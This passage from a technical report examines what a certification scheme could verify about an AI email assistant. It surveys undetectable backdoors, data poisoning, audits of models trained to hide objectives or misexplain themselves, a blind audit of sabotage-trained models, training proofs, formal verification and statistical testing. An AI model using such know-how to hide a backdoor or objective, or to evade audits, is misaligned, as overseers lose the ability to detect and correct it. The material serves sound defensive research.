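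The honest and backdoored networks then differ statistically by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers (n) into 100 (m), this bound is about 0.01, so even an evaluator with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which network has the backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. This could help the owner disguise a forbidden input as a permitted one, although it gives less control than choosing the output.

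Bogdanov and colleagues also show that someone without the key to the random Fourier features construction can efficiently find adversarial examples more powerful than those the key provides. The backdoor remains undetectable, but its owner has no real advantage over other attackers.

Theorists have used indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for making a program's workings unintelligible, to hide backdoors in language models, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* says the technique remains impractical. Another group built backdoors into language models that no efficient attacker can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this construction isn't fully undetectable to someone with white-box access, so an evaluator might see that something is there without being able to find out what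 it does.

Backdoors that enter through training data are easier to deal with. An outsider might poison the filter's training set by adding examples in which every draft containing a hidden pattern is labelled "send". Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that no such pattern can be both easy to install and impossible to reconstruct if information about it reaches the model only through the labels. Training on the poisoned examples teaches the filter the pattern, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and obtain a working detector.

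Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agree with the theorem. The attack and the reconstruction became effective together when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it was a random key that is hard to learn. But an evaluator usually has no labelled examples of a trigger that nobody has discovered. The result also does not cover attackers who set the weights directly or manipulate the randomness in training, and a dishonest vendor can do both.

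### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One reply to the 2022 theorem is that a user may not need to detect a backdoor to be safe from it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. It illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs.

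Suppose n is 100 and a user wants to know 27 + 58. The user picks a random number, say 41, and asks the program for 27 + 41 and 58 − 41 instead of asking for 27 + 58 directly. The answers are 68 and 17, so the user asks for 68 + 17, which is 85. Each of the three answers has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most about 45 per cent of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly right after enough repetitions. An attacker who had corrupted the program's answer to 27 + 58 would gain almost nothing, because the user is very unlikely to ask that question.

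Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine learning tasks. The methods work without access to the weights or assumptions about how the attacker built the model, but the correct answers must follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows of a pattern that would let the email assistant use the filter's answers about random other drafts to work out whether a particular draft leaks private information.

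Another defence runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the answers so that a small secret change no longer matters. According to the 2022 paper, which analyses this method, the user must know roughly how large the secret change can be. According to the 2024 paper, an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers throughout the area around a chosen input, so that the answers for the noisy copies are wrong too.

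A certificate for the email assistant could therefore state that the laboratory found no backdoor in the filter or the language model and name the methods it used, but it shouldn't state that none exists. The vendor could also limit the damage from an undetected backdoor with conventional code that overrides the model when the model breaks a fixed rule.

### Interpretability as design evidence

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it is computing. If they could identify the parts of the filter that recognise a customer's name and show how those parts lead to a decision, that would supply the missing link between requirements and weights. Researchers have tested how close they are to this by training models to have a secret and asking other people, or other AI systems, to find it.

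Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. The successful teams used interpretability but also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour, so the result is better evidence for giving evaluators deep access than for any particular tool.

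A larger comparison found weaker support for interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

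| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus internal "steering" towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat plus many generated openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat plus many generated messages in the user's voice | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Steering is the only method in this table that uses the model's internals, and it made the results worse because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Other white-box tools did better on some models. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the models with stronger training against confessing. For the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

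The most successful tools count as black-box, but they require control over the exact text the model receives, which customers of a hosted assistant often don't have. A certification scheme that gave laboratories only the ordinary chat window would exclude the best methods in this study.

Interpretability provided useful leads. With ordinary chat, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into patterns that people can often label, it found the bias in 8 of 16, because the autoencoder revealed activity related to government and regulation. The agent then confirmed the bias by asking the model about specific laws. But finding no suspicious pattern wouldn't show that a model has no hidden preferences.

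### When a model gives misleading explanations

Black-box methods may do well in such comparisons because test models' outputs tend to reveal what was planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a strong correlation (ρ = 0.79) between how often a model's outputs stated its planted bias and how often a black-box audit found it. A model whose outputs never mentioned its aims might be much harder to catch.

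Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as approving an action only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some learned to explain the true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently explain a false rule. An AI system saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and tried to predict the rest.

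When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. The rules used at most four of ten clearly labelled facts, so the task was far easier than working out why a language model answers an email as it does. Interpretability can't yet supply the design evidence that FIPS 140 requires at level 4, or even at level 1.

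### Can an audit catch a saboteur?

Evaluators can still judge an audit by how often it finds planted faults. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit this way (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). It trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results.

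The researcher classified all five correctly. The agent's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs, although its records contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two. Those examples disappeared when the agent averaged its scores over thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and three models are a small sample. An audit that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5 per cent of the time. A certification body could run many more of these blind tests and publish each laboratory's detection rate. Buyers would then know how far to trust a clean report, at least for the kinds of fault the tests included.

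### Records of how the vendor trained the model

Process claims are more promising because training is ordinary computation, and a vendor can record it. Durand and colleagues list what somebody would need to reproduce a model:

- the training data and labels
- the architecture, final weights and settings
- the versions of the hardware and software
- the initial weights
- the seeds, which are the starting values for the random number generators
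- the training logs

They would require only the architecture, settings, final weights and a separate set of test data for certification. They reason that if the finished model performs well enough in the conditions it will meet, how it was made doesn't matter. That is reasonable for their example, a system that finds runways in camera images, where the main dangers are bad weather and unusual airports, and conventional components check the output. It is less convincing for the email assistant, because testing wouldn't reveal a backdoor the vendor had planted and provides little evidence of whether the vendor trained on customer mail.

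Records can also be false, and *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check them. During training, the vendor regularly saves the weights and records the data used between saves. The evaluator picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the weights saved at the end. Checking 1 per cent of the intervals costs about 1 per cent of the original training, which could still be a large sum. Storage adds to the cost, since 1,000 saved copies of 400 gigabytes each would take up 400 terabytes.

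Because of rounding errors, the results will rarely match exactly, so the evaluator has to allow small differences, which a dishonest vendor can exploit. Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that attackers can fabricate records that pass the check. Sampling can also miss falsified intervals. If the vendor falsified one interval out of 1,000 and the evaluator checks ten at random, the chance of finding it is 1 per cent.

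*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, strengthens the method by using the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. If a saved copy shows no such improvement on data the vendor says it has just used, the record is probably false. Their tests caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. Small amounts of undeclared data are harder to catch, because a few hundred customer emails among billions of documents might change the weights by less than the permitted difference.

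### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. The vendor publishes a commitment, which keeps its training data hidden but stops it from swapping in different data later, and a proof that training on this data produced the certified weights. An evaluator would still need to inspect the data to confirm that it contained no customer mail. If the vendor started from another company's model, it would need a proof for that model too.

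The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues reported one of the more efficient systems in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). For an image classifier with 10 million weights, the vendor needed about 15 minutes to produce the proof for a single training step on 16 images. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Anyone could check the finished proof in about 0.13 seconds. A language model with 200 billion weights is 20,000 times as large, so proving its entire training with this system was far from practical.

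Even a perfect proof that the vendor used the prescribed training method and data would leave a gap, because in the random Fourier features construction the attacker follows both and manipulates only the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore say that somebody must also certify the randomness. The evaluator could supply it, the vendor could prove that it drew the numbers properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one was honest. Choi and colleagues describe a method in which the vendor commits to a random seed before training.

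These precautions work best when the customer chooses the training method and the vendor only supplies computing power. The vendor of the email assistant also chooses the method, the data and the architecture. A proof would confirm that the vendor did what it declared, but the evaluator would still have to judge whether those choices were sensible.

### Which claims could a certificate include?

A laboratory could check some design-level and process claims about the email assistant today. It could give only qualified support to others, and some should be left off the certificate.

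| Claim | Can a laboratory check it? | Evidence, or reason it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The filter has the declared architecture | Yes | Source code and the file of weights |
| The training program implements the declared method | Yes | Source code |
| Every reply passes through the filter | Yes | Server code and tool permissions |
| The vendor did not choose the random numbers used in training | Yes, if arranged beforehand | Randomness supplied by the laboratory, with proof that the vendor used it |
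| The certified weights came from the declared data and method | Partly | Saved copies of the weights and repeated samples of training; full cryptographic proofs only for small models |
| The vendor did not train on customer mail | Partly | Inspection of the declared data; small undeclared additions may escape notice |
| The model has no hidden objective | Partly | An audit by named methods, with the laboratory's detection rate on planted objectives |
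| The model has no backdoor | No | No efficient method can find every backdoor, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold |
| Particular weights implement a particular requirement | No | Current interpretability tools can't establish the link |
| The design guarantees that replies are helpful and safe | No | Nobody has a formal model of either property |

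## What can be proved about a trained network?

An evaluator who can't explain a network's weights may still be able to prove something about its outputs. Formal verification is an attempt either to prove that the network behaves as required on every input in a stated set or to find one on which it doesn't. Unlike testing, which checks one input at a time, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it still supports only a behavioural claim.

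### Proving a property of the toy filter

The toy filter from the previous section blocks a draft if y = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 is above 0, where h₁ = max(0, n), h₂ = max(0, n − 3) and n is the number of other customers' details in the draft. It fails when n is 6 or more, so suppose the vendor makes a narrower claim:

y > 0 for every n from 1 to 5

A verification tool usually begins by passing bounds through the layers. If n is between 1 and 5, then h₁ is between 1 and 5 and h₂ is between 0 and 2. Combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ gives a lower bound on y of 1 − 4 − 0.5 = −3.5. This is below 0, so the tool can't yet conclude anything. The bound is too loose because h₁ is 1 only when n is 1 and h₂ is 2 only when n is 5, so no draft produces both.

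The tool then splits the problem according to whether the second neuron is active:

- If n is between 1 and 3, h₂ is 0. Then y = n − 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
- If n is between 3 and 5, h₂ is n − 3. Then y = 5.5 − n, which is also at least 0.5.

The claim is true in both cases, so the tool has proved it. If the vendor had claimed that the filter works up to n = 6, the second case would have revealed the counterexample.

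This method is called branch and bound. Loose bounds can prevent a proof, but they can't produce a false one if the tool works correctly. The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with every neuron that might be active or inactive, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid checking most cases individually by computing tighter bounds that settle many at once. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), methods based on bounds can make "stupid mistakes" because they overestimate what a network might do, but they work well in practice.

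### From collision avoidance to larger networks

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in 2017. Such a property might require that a network never advise flying straight on when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

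ACAS Xu is now a routine benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

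The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94 per cent of the problems. Its results on six benchmarks show how much the networks and properties vary.

| Benchmark | Weights in the network | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A simulated drone remains stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
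| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | Up to 76,000 | Slight changes to pixels don't change the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition | Up to 7.4 million | Slight camera movements don't change the answer | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels don't change the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |

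Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers worked only on small networks of a simple type. The VGGNet-16 result shows that size is now a less strict limit, but each of its 18 proofs covers only small changes to one particular image and doesn't apply to the next image the network receives. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, have an architecture that is harder to verify. The two in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

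Durand and colleagues also complained that most methods cover noise in individual pixels but miss changes such as shifts in brightness. The indoor benchmark is a step towards more realistic changes, but its camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A certificate reading "verified against camera movement" would be accurate but nearly useless unless it also included the distance.

### A proof for a text filter

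The sentence classifier is the closest of these benchmarks to the email filter. A language model converts a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons uses them to put the sentence in one of two classes. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted all the versions to numbers, and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them. The property to be proved is that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

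Tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these may be harmless, because a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs for the other 418 boxes cover a new rewording only if its numbers fall inside one of those boxes, and they don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

The vendor of the email assistant could use the same method to prove that its filter blocks every draft in 5,000 such boxes. A buyer could not easily tell which drafts the boxes contain, and an attacker would look for a paraphrase outside them.

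### Checking the verification tools

A proof from a verification tool is only as reliable as the tool. The competition penalises answers that are wrong or lack a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 penalised answers, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

False proofs are hard to catch because the competition's organisers normally discover one only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which they could find an attack, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT's answers may all be correct, but it received penalties on two other benchmarks. To help catch false proofs,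 another benchmark in the competition includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Rounding can also make a proof inaccurate for the deployed system. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, so a result very close to the boundary may differ on real hardware. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check. A certification scheme should require this from the start, so that a laboratory can confirm a proof without trusting the tool that found it.

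### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier around the original network. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

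Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change to the image this can withstand. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the top answer for a noisy copy, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than the radius R can alter the new classifier's answer, where

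R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Evaluators usually assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

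R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. Suppose the network labels 97.7 per cent of the cloud "cat" and the rest "dog". An attacker who changes the image moves the centre of the cloud. In the worst case, the centre moves straight towards a flat border that separates the "cat" copies from the "dog" copies. Since only 2.3 per cent of the cloud is beyond the border, the border is two standard deviations (2σ) from the centre. Most of the cloud stays on the "cat" side until the centre crosses the border, so the radius is 2σ.

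### Sampling effort and certified radius

The evaluator can't calculate p_A exactly and has to estimate it from n noisy copies. If the network gives the same answer for all of them, the evaluator can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this lower bound gives the following radii.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
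|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

The network is the same in every row, so the certificate becomes stronger only because the evaluator did more work. The returns diminish quickly, and a radius of 2.5 would require about 24 million copies. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph with 100,000 copies, so at that speed 24 million would take more than seven hours.

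Extra sampling also can't raise the radius past a limit set by how consistently the network answers. If the network gives the top answer for 99 per cent of the copies, the radius is about 0.99 with 1,000 copies and about 1.15 with 100,000, and it can never exceed about 1.16. A scheme that based its levels on the certified radius would therefore measure both the network and the laboratory's budget. The certificate should state the number of copies so that buyers can tell whether two products differ in radius only because one was tested on more copies.

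### How accurate are certified classifiers?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 37 per cent at 1.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 74 per cent at 0.5, 64 per cent at 1.0, 56 per cent at 1.5 and zero at 2.0. Certified accuracy drops suddenly like this because each combination of noise level and sample size has a maximum certifiable radius, such as 1.91 in the last row of the table.

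These are large improvements, but the changes they cover are small. A radius of 1.0 covers an attacker who changes one pixel from black to white, or who changes 1,000 of a photograph's roughly 50,000 pixels by 8 steps on a scale of 255. More noise would allow a larger radius but would make ordinary images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this problem by using a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. This improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by a relative 9 to 17 per cent, but it adds about 60 per cent to the computation for each answer.

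Networks trained for full proofs face a similar trade-off. One network in the VNN-COMP report sorts small images into ten categories and classifies 84 per cent of them correctly. α,β-CROWN could certify 66 per cent of the images against changes of up to 2 steps in every colour value. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures fall to 57 and 35 per cent. A top level that required such proofs could therefore push vendors towards products that make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

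A smoothing certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the vendor has to run the network on many noisy copies of each image in normal use. The classifier sometimes abstains because the vote is too close. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12 per cent of photographs. The certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so a classifier that consistently mistakes a cat for a dog can have a large certified radius.

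Text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly altered pixel. Adding "not" to an email can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve the meaning.

### Statistical certificates for language models

For a whole language model, evaluators can instead certify the probability of an acceptable reply. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators define a distribution of prompts and a minimum rate of acceptable replies, such as 99 per cent. They draw prompts independently from the distribution, judge the replies and calculate a confidence interval for the true rate. The standard method, Clopper–Pearson, works for any sample size and makes no assumptions about the model's internals.

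Suppose the email assistant gives safe replies to 990 of 1,000 hostile emails. The 95 per cent range for its true rate is about 98.2 to 99.5 per cent. The laboratory therefore couldn't certify a rate of at least 99 per cent, even though the assistant achieved exactly 99 per cent in the test. The next section covers how many trials different claims need.

*BEAVER* (2025) replaces part of the sampling with calculation. A tool with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate how likely a particular reply is. Suppose the replies it has examined have a total probability of 97 per cent, and those among them that leak private information have a total probability of 0.2 per cent. The chance of a leak is then between 0.2 per cent, if none of the unexamined replies leak, and 3.2 per cent, if all of them do. This range is certain for that one prompt, provided the tool recognises leaks correctly.

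*BEAVER* still has to sample to get a result for many prompts. Its distributions combine each harmful request with 100 to 200 sets of instructions meant to make the model misbehave, built from collections in earlier certification work by Chaudhary and colleagues. Every combination is equally likely, and the certificate bounds the probability that a prompt drawn this way is risky.

As with the filter, real attackers would reuse any instruction that works, however rare it is in the distribution, rather than draw prompts at random. They could also write something that isn't in the collection. Including more kinds of attack makes the distribution more useful, but an average over any distribution is not a guarantee against someone looking for the worst case. The certificate should therefore include the distribution alongside the probability, or at least a description of how the laboratory built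 it.

### Proofs about effects in the world

The proofs so far concern what a network outputs. To prove that those outputs are safe, an evaluator also needs a mathematical model of the world they affect and a specification of which effects are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) bases its proposal on this combination of world model, specification and verifier, and grades the three parts separately.

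Separate grades make sense because a flawless proof can rest on a poor model. For example, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems in VNN-COMP's drone benchmark, but the drone's movements there come from another neural network, trained to imitate the physics of a drone flying in two dimensions. Another benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. An image generator replaces the camera, and two numbers represent every change in the surroundings. Tools proved 59 of the 60 properties, but none of those proofs covers a puddle or a shadow that the generator can't draw.

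For the email assistant, the world model would have to include how customers and staff react to what they read, and nobody can write such a model that is both complete and precise. A supporter of this approach could argue that the model only needs to be cautious, not complete. An engineer who doesn't know the wind speed can prove that the drone is stable in any wind up to 50 kilometres an hour, and add a sensor that lands it when the wind is stronger. This works well for machines whose physics engineers understand. It works less well for people, because a cautious model would have to allow almost any reaction to an email, so hardly any useful reply would count as provably safe.

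The specification is a similar problem, because nobody has formally defined a safe reply. An evaluator could substitute a rule that code can check, such as a ban on stating any price that isn't in the company's catalogue. The proof would then cover only that rule, and a reply could still mislead the customer about delivery times.

### What could a top level that required proof cover?

No vendor could honestly meet a top level that required proof of everything the email assistant does. If the level required only "a proof about the network", vendors could choose a property narrow enough to prove easily, such as stability when a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. The scheme would have to set the property to be proved, the minimum range of inputs the proof must cover, and the network's minimum accuracy on ordinary inputs.

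| Part of the assistant | What the certificate could truthfully claim | What would remain outside |
|---|---|---|
| Server and tool permissions | Proof that every reply passes through the filter | Faults in the hardware or the specification |
| Exact rules, such as the check on order numbers | Proof that the code blocks every number belonging to another customer | Numbers written in a form the code doesn't recognise |
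| Learned filter | Proof of correct answers in stated boxes, with the share of test drafts they contain | Paraphrases outside the boxes; the model that converts text to numbers |
| Language model | A statistical limit on the rate of bad replies to a published distribution of emails | Emails from an attacker who searches for failures |

The first two rows resemble the formal model of the security policy that FIPS 140 already requires from vendors at level 4. The last row isn't a proof about individual replies, so a scheme should label it differently.

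The vendor could also prove that the server gives the model only the mail of the customer it is answering and erases everything else between conversations. This proof would support the first assurance more than any claim about the learned components would.

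## How much testing would each level need?

The best behavioural claim a laboratory can make about the email assistant's language model is a statistical limit on how often its replies go wrong. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed to support that limit. Modest claims are practical to test, but the number of tests grows in proportion to the reliability claimed. The calculation is not valid when somebody chooses the emails to cause a failure.

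### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose the assistant leaks private information in a fraction p of its replies to a stated mix of emails. The laboratory draws n emails at random from that mix. The probability that it sees no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The laboratory then finds the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so

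p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials with no failures, a laboratory can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 replies | 299 replies |
| 1 in 1,000 replies | 2,995 replies |
| 1 in a million replies | About 3 million replies |
| 1 per billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

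The 95 per cent describes the test and is not the probability that the assistant is safe. If 100 vendors submitted assistants that leak once per 1,000 replies on average, about five of them would get through 2,995 emails without a leak. A single vendor that submitted the same assistant 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one clean run. If an AI scheme allowed repeated submissions and listed only the products that passed, as FIPS 140 does, its stated confidence would be too high.

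A laboratory can still support a limit of 1 in 1,000 if it finds one leak in about 4,740 emails, or two in about 6,290. However, it has to choose the number of emails beforehand, because a laboratory that stops whenever the results look good will pass too many products. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, publishes a tool called optstop that runs more trials where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise enough. This saves money, but a certification scheme that used it would have to adjust the confidence calculation.

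### When 3,000 emails are not 3,000 trials

Suppose a tester writes 30 hostile emails and a program rewords each of them 100 times. If all the versions of an email succeed or fail together, the tester has run only 30 independent trials, and a test with no leaks puts an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the leak rate instead of 0.1 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses this kind of problem by adding a second unknown, the probability that a system fails again immediately after a failure.

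In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe independence as "only approximate, at best" for a self-driving car's safety monitor, because the monitor makes a rapid series of related decisions. They add that the monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should, and that a log that only counts failures can lead even an assessor who is trying to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The email filter has the same two kinds of failure, so a certificate should give separate rates for blocked harmless drafts and missed leaks.

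The laboratory also has to recognise leaks when they occur. If the program that judges the replies catches only a fraction d of the leaks, a clean run limits the true leak rate to 3/(dn). Catching only half the leaks therefore doubles the number of emails needed to reach the same limit. The laboratory can estimate d by planting replies with known leaks, but if the program always misses a certain kind of paraphrase, testing more emails won't reveal those leaks.

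### Reliability that testing cannot reach

Developers of software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into these limits long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a single failure.

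Butler and Finelli also consider whether engineers, who usually fix each fault they find, could extrapolate from the improvement so far instead of testing the final version. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the last of those faults would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

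The email assistant has an advantage over a flight controller because a laboratory can test it much faster than customers use it. At ten replies a second, 3 million replies take about three and a half days. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can measure very high reliability in a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing. Judging the assistant's replies is harder. People who spent a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, so the laboratory would have to use an automated judge and accept that it would miss some kinds of failure.

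Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered redundancy and good engineering practice as well as testing. They concluded that all this evidence combined would still fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. People later cited them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they set no such number, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They add that cheap computing has made large simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and how results are judged now matter more.

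When a claim is very strong, those doubts can account for most of the expected failure rate. Suppose the case for one failure per billion hours has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, and that the true rate would then be one per 1,000 hours. The expected rate, averaged over both possibilities, is about one per 100,000 hours, 10,000 times worse than claimed. The chance of a mistake may be higher than 1 per cent. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) asks what regulators and insurers should do when the expensive analyses behind such claims are "so often wrong".

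### Using evidence from before the test

The 3/n rule does not use anything the laboratory knew before testing. Bayesian methods start with a probability based on earlier evidence and update it with the test results. They usually require a complete set of starting probabilities, which assessors tend to choose for mathematical convenience. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only two inputs from the assessor: a confidence θ that the system already meets some ambitious goal ε, and a lower limit on any realistic failure rate. The method then assumes the least favourable starting probabilities that fit those inputs.

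For a run without failures, the worst case is a system that either only just meets the goal ε or only just misses the claimed limit p. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in the limit then takes about

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) ÷ (p − ε)

trials. The 19 is the ratio of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers did in 2013. The 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million. One who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million, more than if they had used the simple rule.

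The same formula works for the email assistant. Suppose the vendor claims fewer than one leak in a million replies, and the laboratory is 90 per cent confident from other evidence that the rate is below one in 100 million. About 755,000 replies without a leak would then be enough, instead of 3 million. The other evidence could be a proof that the server gives the model only the mail of the customer it is answering. Zhao and colleagues similarly expect confidence in a car to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

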